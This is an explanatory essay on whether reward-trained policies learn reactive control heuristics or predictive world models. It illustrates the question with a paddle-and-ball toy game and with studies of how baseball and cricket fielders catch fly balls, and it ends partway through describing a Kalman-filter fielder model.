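# Do policies trained by reward learn shortcut heuristics or world models, and how do they generalize?

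## What separates a control heuristic from a world model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Researchers call the program the "agent" and everything it acts on the "environment". Developers have used reinforcement learning to create game-playing programs and robot controllers, and now also use it to train language models that browse the web or write code.

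An agent can earn reward by predicting what will happen and acting on that prediction, or by following a rule that reacts to what it senses at the moment, as people may do when they run to catch a fly ball. Both kinds of agent can get a perfect score in training, so we can't tell from the score which kind training has produced. The difference matters once conditions change, and we need other evidence to identify it.

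### Rewards, policies and models

At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The *policy* maps what the agent has observed so far, and its goal if it has one, to its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions and the goal g. The policy uses the history because a single observation often doesn't determine the state. In an example from Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that sees a door may be in any of many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action.

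The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that a policy can be anything from a lookup table to a procedure that searches through possible futures. The term therefore doesn't specify how an agent chooses its actions. Language-model agents can also be described as policies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a language model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model in a loop and runs its tools.

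Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and about 0.84 if it needs 17. Many algorithms also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from each state. The formula has no term for forecast accuracy. Training may produce forecasting if it increases reward, but a simpler rule that collects the same reward scores equally well.

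A *model-based* agent uses an explicit model of its environment, either learned or supplied by its designers, to compare actions before taking them or to generate simulated experience for training. A *model-free* agent learns its policy or value function directly from experience. These labels describe how engineers built the agent, so a large network trained as a model-free agent might still learn to compute something that works like a model while learning to collect reward.

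*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which an agent is trained and those in which it is used. For example, a robot trained in a simulator encounters real friction and lighting, or a game-playing agent faces faster opponents than it did in training. An unseen level from the same random generator as the training levels is not a shift in this sense. Under a shift, some agents lose their skill, and others keep it but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

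### A paddle and a falling ball

Even in a very small game, two policies can score the same in training and behave differently afterwards. A ball starts in column 0, four rows above a paddle. It falls one row per step and drifts to the right at a constant speed. The paddle is three columns wide and starts centred on column 4, so it covers columns 3 to 5. At each of the four steps, the paddle can move one column or stay put.

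The "follow the ball" rule moves the paddle one column toward wherever the ball is now. It is a *control heuristic*, a rule that picks actions from currently sensed quantities without predicting future states. The other policy computes where the ball will come down:

landing column = present column + drift per step × steps left

It measures the drift by comparing two successive positions of the ball, so it has to stay still for the first step. The table gives the ball's column and the paddle's centre.

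| Steps taken | Slow ball | Paddle, follow the ball | Paddle, landing column | Fast ball | Paddle, follow the ball | Paddle, landing column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Result | | catch (covers 2–4) | catch (covers 3–5) | | miss (covers 3–5) | catch (covers 6–8) |

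After one step, the fast ball has moved from column 0 to column 2, with three steps left. The policy that computes the landing column gets 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 and moves the paddle right. The follower spends its first two steps moving left toward the ball, which is about to pass overhead, and then can't get back in time to catch it. If training had contained only slow balls, both policies would have caught all of them.

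Psychologists who study interception make nearly the same distinction. *Prospective Control in Catching*, a study of how people catch with a sideways hand movement, distinguishes "predictive control", in which people move based on an estimate of where and when contact will happen, from "prospective control", in which they continuously adjust the movement using current information, without knowing the place or time precisely.

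### Three things that go by the name "world model"

The landing-column policy plainly predicts something, but whether it has a world model depends on how the term is defined. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it, as Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. The term is now used much more broadly. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) counts even a video generator as a kind of world model, although it has no explicit representation of three-dimensional structure. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a more useful scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A map of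 the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show how the orbits would change if the Sun were heavier.

The weakest thing that people call a world model in a trained policy is an encoding of the present state in the network's activations, which corresponds to Andreas's map. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this formally. Let w be the state of the world, z the network's activations once it has received its observation of w, and φ(w) the fact of interest, such as the ball's column. The network contains a model of that fact if some simple function g, typically a linear one, satisfies g(z) ≈ φ(w). Researchers look for g by training a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that predicts the fact from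 the activations. The definition deliberately leaves out what actions lead to, and *state representation* is a plainer name for what it describes.

A probe can also succeed for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add the condition that no function as simple as the probe can read the fact straight from the raw input. They add a parallel condition for the output. The input condition is hard to meet in the paddle game. Suppose the network receives the last two frames as pixels. The landing column is the present column times one more than the steps left, minus the previous column times the steps left. For the fast ball after one step, that is 2 × 4 − 0 × 3 = 8. Each pixel position fixes both a column and a number of steps left, so a fixed weight per pixel is enough to compute this. A probe that finds the landing column inside the network has therefore found something that was already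 in the pixels.

From here on, "world model" means a predictor of how the environment's state changes after an action. This is stronger than an encoding of the present state, which, as Zhu notes, does not by itself specify how the environment evolves. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a world model as a learned function that takes the present state and an action and returns the predicted next state and reward. Its output must also be usable as its next input, so that it can forecast many steps ahead. Zhu also separates predictors that take the agent's action into account from those that only extrapolate, as a video predictor does. The landing-column formula extrapolates, which is enough for a ball that the paddle cannot influence, though the policy must also have the effect of its own moves built in somewhere.

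The evidence that an agent predicts its environment is a forecast that can be checked against what happens, ideally several steps ahead and for actions the agent would not normally take. Model-free agents seldom output such forecasts. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for an implicit one in agents trained on a game involving food, water and diamonds. They found that the value function distinguished a diamond that was merely present from one the agent could collect, which typically takes a tool such as a pickaxe, and they concluded that the value function forms a world model. That conclusion seems too strong. A value function returns an expected sum of rewards. If that sum rises when the agent holds a pickaxe, the network has learned a rule about what leads to reward, but it need not compute the next state.

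An agent may use a predictor to choose its actions, but it can also contain a predictor that it doesn't use this way. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and warns that conflating them hides whether a failure came from wrong dynamics or a wrong objective. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two parts, one containing a good world model and the other containing everything that the output depends on. Probing finds the world model, even though it has no effect on the output.

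Showing that a network uses a representation requires an *intervention*, which means changing the activations or one feature of the environment to see whether behaviour changes too. Li and colleagues cite an early example in which a network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. When the experimenters held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron encoded a fact about the present, so the experiment showed that the network used a state representation but did not show forecasting. The matching experiment for the paddle would change the internal prediction of the landing column from 8 to 0. If the paddle then turned left, that would show that the policy was using the forecast to steer.

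### Stable regularities and accidents of training

Follow-the-ball fails on the fast ball, but when the ball drifts no faster than the paddle can move, the rule catches every ball within the paddle's reach, from any starting column. Once the paddle reaches the ball's column, it trails by at most one column, and it is wide enough to cover that gap.

If every training ball starts in column 0 and drifts one column per step, every ball lands on column 4, and a paddle that never moves catches them all. A ball that starts in column 2 and drifts at the same speed lands on column 6. The follower finishes centred on column 5 and catches it, but the motionless paddle misses. Staying still was a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on a correlation present in training but not required by the task.

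The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules are more than a poor substitute for calculation. In *Embodied Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (2021) measures a heuristic by how well it matches an environment, meaning how likely it is to achieve a given goal there. For example, beginning sailors learn to watch another boat and change course quickly if the angle of gaze stays constant. The rule contains no estimate of where the boats would meet. It works on every lake because two boats on steady courses will collide if they draw closer while the angle between them stays fixed.

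A shortcut works only while the correlation it relies on holds. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the training set: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three also work on new pictures made the same way, so testing on those can't reveal which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and object. Animals also learn shortcuts, and the paper describes laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours on the walls of a maze but were smelling the paint.

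The distinction between a heuristic and a shortcut is less firm than these cases suggest, because it depends on what counts as the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the game's designer always meant to include fast balls, then following the ball is also a shortcut, and training only on slow balls created the correlation it relies on. Predicting where the ball will land can also be a shortcut, because the landing-column formula assumes a constant drift, and a single bounce off a side wall would make its prediction wrong.

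### Different policies, identical moves

Even a policy's moves with the fast ball do not prove that it predicts. A rule could respond only to the slant of the line from the paddle to the ball, which is the number of columns the ball is to the left divided by the number of rows it is above. The paddle moves right if the slant has shrunk since the last step, moves left if it has grown, and otherwise stays. This is a crude form of keeping a constant bearing angle, or moving so that the direction to the target does not rotate. With the slow ball, the slant stays at 1 and the paddle never moves. With the fast ball, the slant runs 4/4, 2/3, 1/2, 0/1, and the paddle's centre goes 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, exactly as it does under the policy that computes the landing column.

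A lookup table with the right entries would make the same moves as a policy that uses a world model. Li and colleagues do not infer a world model from perfect accuracy, because a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences. Márquez and Treviño (2026), in *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, also conclude that when people steer a cursor to a moving target, similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. They add that the movements in such experiments usually look like a blend of anticipation and correction, so it may be wrong to ask which of the two a given policy uses. Geirhos and colleagues propose a default for such cases, adapted from a maxim of animal psychology: never credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its performance. This rule usefully assigns the burden of proof, but it is not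 evidence of what any particular network computes.

Telling the candidate policies apart requires a test on which they behave differently. Suppose the fast ball is hidden for the last look before it lands. A policy that has stored its forecast still moves to column 7 and catches the ball. The slant rule has nothing to respond to, so it stays on column 6 and misses. The rule can be patched by adding "if the ball vanishes, repeat the last move", and then it makes the catch too. Each new kind of test may require another patch, but there is a limit to this patching, because *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, one can recover an approximation of the environment's dynamics from its policy alone.

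## Do people catch a fly ball by rule or by prediction?

A fielder running to catch a high ball in baseball or cricket faces a harder version of the paddle's problem. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, plotted the paths of three balls launched by a machine at 45° toward a fielder 45 m away. One lands 5 m in front of the fielder, one reaches him and one lands 5 m behind him, but the three paths nearly coincide for the first 840 milliseconds. By then, the fielders in the experiment had already started running in the right direction on 74% of their catches.

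One explanation is that the fielder calculates where the ball will land. In a passage quoted by Gigerenzer, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that something "functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations" goes on subconsciously. According to Gigerenzer, the calculation requires the ball's initial speed and angle, its mass, air resistance and the strength of gravity. Even then, the formula ignores wind and spin. The rival explanation is that the fielder uses a control heuristic, which steers them to the right place without calculating where that is.

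The two accounts usually send the fielder along much the same path, so separating them takes a ball for which the paths differ.

### Why a steady rise means a catch

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman identified a quantity that a fielder could steer by. Suppose the ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye height, travels at a constant horizontal speed v and returns to eye height after T seconds. Without air resistance, its height above eye level after t seconds is g t (T − t) / 2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A fielder at the landing point stands vT from the bat, so the ball still has a horizontal distance of v(T − t) to cover. Let α be the elevation angle, which is the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. Its tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance:

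tan α = [g t (T − t) / 2] / [v (T − t)] = g t / (2v)

The time left, T − t, cancels, so tan α rises at the constant rate g / (2v) until the catch. It doesn't cancel for a fielder who stands too far forward, who sees the rise speed up, or too far back, who sees it slow down. The table gives the values for a ball that travels horizontally at 10 m/s for 3 seconds and lands 30 m from the bat.

| Fielder's distance from the bat | tan α after 1 s | tan α after 2 s | Rise between 1 s and 2 s | What the fielder should do |
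|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49, the same as before | stay |
| 35 m | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.26, slower | run forward |
| 25 m | 0.65 | 1.96 | 1.31, faster | run back |

A worked problem from Open Book Publishers reaches the same result with almost no calculation by running the catch backwards in time. The ball then leaves the fielder's hands like any thrown ball, so it doesn't matter whether it originally came off a bat or a roof.

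The rise is also steady for a fielder who runs at the constant speed that gets him to the landing point just as the ball arrives. The fielder at 35 m has to cover 5 m in 3 seconds, or about 1.7 m/s. He and the ball then approach each other at 11.7 m/s, and tan α rises by 0.42 every second. Chapman suggested that fielders could follow a rule of running so that tan α rises at a constant rate, which psychologists now call *optical acceleration cancellation* (OAC). If the rise slows down, the ball will fall short and the fielder should run forward faster. If it speeds up, the ball will go over his head and he should slow down or run back.

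Chapman's proof covers only balls that fly in a parabola and fielders who run at a constant speed. Air resistance keeps real balls from following a parabola, and McLeod and Dienes cite an estimate that it shortens the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%. They also point out that a fielder can't choose the right constant speed without already knowing where and when the ball will land.

Their own argument for the rule doesn't depend on either assumption. α falls to 0° if the ball drops in front of the fielder and reaches 90° if it passes overhead. Suppose α stays between these limits until the ball is back at eye height. The ball's height has then shrunk to zero while the ratio of height to distance, tan α, has remained positive and finite. The distance must therefore have shrunk to zero too, so the fielder has the ball. If tan α rises at a constant rate, it is still positive and finite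 at the end of the flight, so the argument holds for any such rate and any shape of flight.

For example, suppose the fielder at 35 m stands still for the first second, then runs so that the ball keeps rising in his view at the rate he sees at that moment, 0.35 per second. He starts slowly, covering 1.8 m in the next second and the remaining 3.2 m in the last. He passes the 30 m mark just as the ball arrives, running at about 3.4 m/s. His speed changes throughout the run, and he gets there without computing where the ball will land.

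Gigerenzer calls rules of this kind the "gaze heuristic". In the best-known and simplest version, the player looks at the ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This also keeps α between 0° and 90°, but McLeod and Dienes explain why it works poorly while the ball is still rising. If the fielder at 35 m kept the angle at its value after one second, he would have to back up to 45 m by the end of the next second and then run 15 m forward in the last one. The angle has to increase for him to set off in the right direction. Letting it grow at a constant rate doesn't work well either, because it can pass 90° before he reaches the ball. Increasing the tangent at a constant rate avoids this, because the tangent rises more steeply as the angle approaches 90°, so the angle has to grow more and more slowly.

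### How fielders run

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled players, including a professional footballer and a man who had played professional-level cricket. A bowling machine fired about 50 balls straight toward each player, to land up to about 10 m in front of or behind him. The researchers used the film and the known launch speed to calculata what each player saw as he ran. The fielders typically waited for about half a second, accelerated until the acceleration of tan α reached zero, and then adjusted their speed to keep it there. In a sample of 42 successful catches, that acceleration departed reliably from zero in only three.

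Their running speeds followed no such pattern. On long runs they accelerated all the way, and on short ones they accelerated and then slowed down. In two trials with the same fielder, the ball was headed for a spot about 6 m behind his starting position. He caught one ball but started too slowly for the other. On that trial the acceleration of tan α stayed positive, and he kept speeding up until the ball passed just over his outstretched hand.

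The fielders were also nearly always still moving when they made the catch. In a second experiment, the researchers raised the launch angle from 45° to 64°, which kept the ball in the air for about four seconds instead of three, and compared six runs of 8 to 10 m by one fielder. He ran more slowly when the ball was in the air longer and again arrived at the same time as the ball, although he could have got there early and waited. McLeod and Dienes took this as a sign that fielders do not know where the ball will land, since a fielder who knew would have no reason to risk arriving at the last moment.

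That inference is weaker than it seems, because a fielder who knew where and when the ball would land could also arrive just as it did, by dividing the distance left by the time left and running at that speed. McLeod and Dienes concede that they did not test what the fielders knew, and that the fielders might have known where the ball would land without using that knowledge.

Critics have also questioned whether people can see optical acceleration well enough to use it, since human vision is not very sensitive to acceleration. In 2002 Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets measured the smallest acceleration observers could detect, and argued that catchers start moving in the right direction while the optical acceleration is still below that threshold. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* replies that their analysis assumed no air resistance. The case against OAC is considerably weaker with realistic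 flights. A fielder also doesn't need to compute a tangent. McLeod and Dienes suggest that people may let the angle of gaze rise more slowly the higher it gets, which would have the same effect.

### Balls to the side

OAC determines whether a fielder runs forward or back, so the fielder needs something more for a ball that goes to one side. One possibility is that the fielder keeps the ball at a constant bearing angle, as the slant rule roughly did for the paddle. Zhao and Warren (2017) note in *Intercepting a moving target* that people who walk to intercept something take a path that appears to anticipate its course. A walker can produce such a path from current visual information alone by keeping the target at a constant bearing angle.

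Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed a single rule for both dimensions in 1995. In their theory, the *linear optical trajectory* (LOT), the fielder runs so that the ball appears to move along a straight line. Let β be the horizontal angle between the direction to the ball's starting point and the direction to the point on the ground beneath the ball. The apparent path is straight if the ratio tan α / tan β stays constant. The fielder should run back if the path bends upward and forward if it bends downward. McBeath and his colleagues found that the ratio stayed roughly constant while fielders ran, and that fielders took slightly curved routes, as the theory predicts.

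*Toward a Unified Fielder Theory* (McLeod, Reed and Dienes, 2001) tested LOT with tennis balls launched from a height of nearly 15 m. The six fielders started only 13.5 m away horizontally and had less than two seconds for each catch, so the angles were much larger than in the 1995 data. The bend in the ball's optical path before a fielder started to run forward or back predicted the fielder's direction on 51 of 88 catches, which is not reliably better than chance. The acceleration of tan α over the same period predicted it on 81 of 88.

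McLeod and colleagues also had a simpler explanation for the curved routes. Fielders committed to moving left or right about 220 milliseconds before they committed to moving forward or back. By then they had covered part of the sideways distance, which bends the route whichever rule they follow.

In *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, the same researchers (McLeod, Reed and Dienes, 2006) extend OAC to balls that go to the side. They propose that the fielder meets two separate constraints. He keeps tan α rising at a constant rate, as before, and also keeps his gaze rotating horizontally at a constant rate, which may be zero. The required elevation angle fixes his distance from the point beneath the ball, which gives a circle on the ground, and the required horizontal direction gives a line. He goes where the line crosses the circle, and this determines his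 speed and direction without his choosing either.

To compare the theories, they simulated fielders for 165 of the real catches. Each simulated fielder copied the real one for the first 600 milliseconds and then followed one of the two rules. On average, the generalized OAC fielder was 19.0 cm from the real path and the LOT fielder 22.4 cm. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and the positions measured from the film were off by about 16 cm. Generalized OAC can also fit more paths, because it allows several strategies for moving sideways. In an easier task with five fielders, three drew level with the ball and stayed level, and two got ahead of it and then slowed down. LOT can't account for both patterns, and it doesn't naturally explain how fielders catch a ball that comes straight at them, for which β stays at zero. These are good reasons to prefer generalized OAC to LOT,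 but they don't show whether fielders predict, because the simulation did not include a fielder who predicts.

### Changing the flight

Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren included prediction among the theories they tested in 2009. Eight baseball players and four softball players from varsity teams wore head-mounted displays and ran after virtual balls in a room 40 feet square (Brown University, 2010). On some trials, the ball's vertical motion changed in mid-flight, which put it on a physically impossible path.

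The three theories predict different responses to the change. If players predict the landing point from the early part of the flight, they should keep running toward it. If they follow LOT, they should also change their sideways movement, because LOT ties the vertical angle to the horizontal one. If they follow OAC, they should run forward or back just enough to cancel the new optical acceleration. The players did what OAC predicts. Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

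The experiment rules out a fielder who predicts once and then runs to the spot. It is much weaker evidence against one who keeps revising the prediction, because that fielder would also respond to the change. Some defenders of prediction did have the simpler version in mind. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, Chodosh and colleagues hold that real fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at top speed and wait. Their example is Willie Mays, who turned his back on a long fly ball in the 1954 World Series, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. But the catch is famous because fielders so rarely do this. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) points out that fielders in experiments keep watching the ball as they run, even when it is going to pass overhead. They would need to keep watching to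 revise a prediction, but not to act on one they had already finished making.

McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008), in *Paradoxical pop-ups*, modelled high fly balls that spin so strongly that their paths form cusps or loops near the top. The optical rules would misdirect a fielder under such a ball, and even professionals waver. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite the work as evidence that fielders maintain OAC even in extreme cases. The wavering does fit OAC, which would send a player first one way and then the other. But a player who predicted the landing point without accounting for spin could go wrong in a similar way, so the wavering is evidence only against accurate prediction.

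### Balls out of reach

Fielders also seem to recognize uncatchable balls in a way that OAC can't explain. Postma and colleagues fired tennis balls toward six people with long experience of ball sports and asked them to shout "no" as soon as they realized that they couldn't make the catch. A fielder who relies on OAC can discover this only by running flat out and finding that the optical acceleration still isn't zero, because he can't judge distance from the angle. A ball 1 m up and 1 m away has the same elevation angle as a ball 10 m up and 10 m away, but the fielder may need to change his speed by very different amounts to catch them.

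The participants shouted "no" on 218 of the analysed trials, after 1.42 seconds on average, while running below their top speed. Their speeds show that the judgment came from something other than OAC. They never caught a ball after shouting "no", but this is weak evidence that their judgments were accurate, since people who have just declared a ball uncatchable have little reason to keep chasing it. Postma and colleagues call for a new theory of how people control their running that accounts for what a given runner can do. They don't conclude that fielders simulate the ball's flight, and a rough sense of how far away the ball will land might be enough. A fielder could use that sense to decide whether to run at all, and then use OAC to guide the running.

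### When the ball disappears

Hiding the ball is a clearer test of the accounts, as it was in the paddle game. In 2015, Huaiyong Zhao and Warren reviewed such experiments and others on walking and hand movements. *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* describes the three positions they distinguished. Currently available stimuli drive the action in strong on-line control, an internal model of the world drives it in strong model-based control, and both drive it in a hybrid.

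Zhao and Warren argued that an internal model is neither necessary nor sufficient for normal performance. It is unnecessary if current visual information is enough to control the action, and insufficient if people do worse without that information. They allowed that people might use simple fallback strategies when vision fails, but thought these much weaker than a general model of the world.

People get worse at intercepting a target the longer it is out of sight, which supports the second half of the argument. The first half is harder to establish, because showing that a rule based on current vision could produce a catch doesn't show that people use it, particularly when a predictor would take nearly the same path. A predictor that constantly updates also needs to see the ball, so we would expect poor performance without vision under either account.

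Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, had people intercept moving targets that changed speed, and hid some of the targets. Participants learned to adjust their heading before the change. After it, they adapted to the new speed if they could see the target, but turned by a constant angle if it was hidden. Zhao found no evidence in these results for an internal model of the target's motion. The constant turn resembles the patch that makes the paddle repeat its last move when the ball vanishes. The learned adjustment is more ambiguous, because either a model of the target or a habit of turning a little at a certain point would produce it.

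In a different task, people's errors looked much more like those of prediction. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, asked 24 people to move a picture of an outfielder with a computer mouse and click when the ball reached him. On some trials, gravity suddenly dropped to zero or doubled during the ball's descent. In one session the whole flight was visible. In another, the ball disappeared half a second after any change in gravity and stayed hidden for the last 750 to 1,250 milliseconds of its flight.

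If people fill in the hidden part of a ball's flight by assuming Earth's gravity, they should expect a weightless ball to come down earlier and nearer than it does, and a ball under doubled gravity to come down later and farther away than it does. People who had not seen the altered flights before made these errors. Those who had watched the full flights about a month earlier also used what they had seen. When the ball stayed in view throughout, participants combined prediction with continuous correction.

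This is good evidence that people can extrapolate a ball's motion and that they account for gravity when they do. But the participants sat at a screen and watched the ball cross it from left to right, so they lacked the view from beneath the ball that OAC depends on. The experiment therefore can't show whether a running fielder who has that view also extrapolates.

Studies of eye movements are hard to apply to outfielders for a similar reason. Arthur, Vine and colleagues (2024), in *The role of prediction and visual tracking strategies during manual interception*, note that some targets move too fast for the eyes to follow smoothly, so people make predictive saccades, which are quick jumps of gaze to a place the target hasn't reached yet. Cricket batsmen do this. But an outfielder has far more time than a batsman facing a fast bowler, and can follow the ball with his gaze for nearly its whole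 flight.

Some researchers argue that catching even a visible ball requires prediction, because signals take time to travel from the eye to the muscles, so actions based on sight are always slightly late. In *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, Bingham (2021) disputes this for reaching movements. Bingham's models remain stable despite the delay, without an internal model, when the controller uses information about time instead of distance. Delay alone therefore doesn't show that catching requires prediction, although a result for reaching may not carry over to a 10-metre run.

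The evidence so far fits a mixture of strategies, in which people steer by what they see when the ball is visible and extrapolate when it isn't. *Computational elements of natural vision* raises the question of how people would decide when to switch. One line of work answers this by deriving the strategies from a single optimal control problem. Even a mixture would leave open what people do while they can see the ball.

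### Ten per cent more gravity

Changing gravity can separate OAC from prediction even while the ball is visible. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a predictor out of things that a fielder can see, together with two constants that they assume he knows, the strength of gravity and the size of the ball. If a ball of diameter s takes up an angle θ in the field of view, it is about s / θ away. Multiplying that distance by the rate at which α rises at launch gives the ball's upward speed, and a ball that goes up at speed u comes back down after 2u / g. Therefore:

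time left = (2 / g) × (s / θ) × (rate of rise of α)

For a football 0.22 m across that starts 40 m away, θ is 0.0055 radians. If α rises at 0.43 radians per second, the formula gives a flight of 3.5 seconds. Multiplying the ball's horizontal velocity by the time left then gives the landing place. The simulated fielder repeats these estimates as he moves, and aims for a speed equal to the distance he has left divided by the time left. Like the fielders McLeod and Dienes filmed, he tends to arrive with the ball instead of waiting for it.

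Now suppose gravity is 10% stronger, but the experimenters launch the ball upward faster so that it still lands in the same place after 3.5 seconds. A person who assumes Earth's gravity will expect the ball to stay up for 3.85 seconds and travel farther than it does. That person should err on the side of moving back, whether the ball lands in front of them or behind them.

OAC predicts a different pattern. The ball is 10% higher at every moment, so for a fielder in any given position, tan α and its acceleration are also 10% greater. The acceleration keeps the same sign, so the fielder gets a stronger signal and should run forward more readily for a ball that falls short and back more readily for one that goes long. The two accounts therefore agree about balls that land behind him but make opposite predictions about balls that land in front.

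Aguado and López-Moliner tested 12 people in virtual reality and analysed 11, excluding one whose eye-tracking data were too noisy. The ball started 40 m away and landed 3 m from the participant's starting point, in one of ten directions. The ball's diameter and the strength of gravity were each normal, 10% lower or 10% higher. Each person completed 900 trials. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight. Participants moved to where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye height. They received no feedback.

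Gravity clearly affected the direction people moved while the ball was still visible (F = 64.4, p < 0.001, η² = 0.19). When gravity was stronger, they kept farther from the ball. Their paths to balls in front curved more, because they delayed moving forward, and their paths to balls behind curved less. A simulated fielder that used generalized OAC showed the opposite trend for balls in front. It still could not reproduce the human pattern when the researchers refitted one and then two terms of its controller as gravity changed.

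The predictor could, provided it used a blend of Earth's gravity and the gravity in the simulation:

g used = 0.192 × Earth's gravity + 0.808 × simulated gravity

The weight of 0.192 fitted the paths best, which means that people relied mostly on the gravity they were seeing. They could estimate it from the ball's apparent size and how fast it rose. With gravity 10% stronger, this blend makes a 3.5-second flight seem only about 0.06 seconds longer than it is. That error still moves the expected landing point by more than half a metre at the start, because the ball is travelling toward the player at over 10 m/s.

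The predictor also matched people's speeds better, accounting for 98% of the variation in average speed both sideways and in depth. Generalized OAC accounted for 94% and 96%, and did not reproduce the way people slowed their sideways movement after about 1.5 seconds. This is weaker evidence than the direction of the gravity effect, because both controllers fit well and the researchers tuned both to people's average paths.

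The ball's size barely affected the paths (p = 0.083) but did affect the button presses. People pressed too early for oversized balls and too late under stronger gravity, as the formula implies for someone who expects normal size and gravity. A weight of about 0.5 on the expected values fitted these presses better than 0.192. People apparently relied more on what they already knew once they had nothing to look at, which agrees with Bosco and colleagues' findings.

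When gravity is normal, the predictor and generalized OAC produce nearly indistinguishable paths. Aguado and López-Moliner argue that their results therefore don't contradict the 2009 experiment, which did not vary gravity. If they are right, that experiment favours OAC over LOT and over a single early prediction, but not over a prediction that the fielder keeps updating. The impossible flights from 2009 would be a good further test of their predictor.

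Their own evidence comes from only 11 people, who could cover the 3 m in about 3.5 seconds at walking pace. The fielders whom McLeod and Dienes filmed had to run up to 10 m, some of them with no time to spare. The lack of feedback may also matter. Outfielders have years of catches and misses to learn from, while these participants couldn't find out that their expectations about gravity were causing errors. The virtual balls also flew without air resistance, which the predictor leaves out and OAC can handle.

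Aguado and López-Moliner lean toward treating gravity as a constraint that describes the environment, and they do not conclude that the brain simulates the ball's flight. They allow that people might get gravity's value from optical cues without storing it internally. Their predictor starts from the same elevation angle as OAC and adds the ball's apparent size, the two constants and an explicit estimate of where and when the ball will land.

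## When is a reactive rule the best policy?

Under normal gravity, a fielder who continually predicts the ball's flight runs nearly the same path as one who follows OAC. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*. They simulated a predicting fielder with human limits on speed and eyesight, and computed how it should run and where it should look. When the fielder could keep the ball in view, its runs were consistent with all the main rules psychologists had proposed.

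### A fielder that plans

The simulation's state consists of the ball's position and velocity, the fielder's position and velocity on the ground, and its gaze direction. At each step, the fielder chooses how hard and in which direction to push off, and how fast to turn its gaze. In *Modeling and learning of optimal strategies*, a master's thesis on the same model, Belousov (2016) takes the speed limits from running records. The fielder can reach 12 m/s running forward, as Usain Bolt did, but only 6 m/s running backward.

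The fielder gets a noisy reading of the ball's position, and the noise depends on where it is looking. With the thesis's settings, the variance of each coordinate is:

variance = distance to the ball × [10 × (1 − cos Ω) + 0.01]

Here Ω is the angle between the fielder's gaze and the direction to the ball. If the ball is 20 m away and the fielder looks straight at it, the variance is 0.2 m², a typical error of about 0.45 m. Looking 30° to one side raises the typical error to 5.2 m. If the fielder turns its back on the ball, the error is 20 m, which makes the reading useless.

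Since no single reading can be trusted, the fielder maintains a *belief*, which is a best estimate of the state together with a measure of its uncertainty. It updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method with two steps. First it predicts the next state, using a model in which the ball follows a parabola with small random disturbances. Then it moves the prediction part of the way toward the new reading:

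new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

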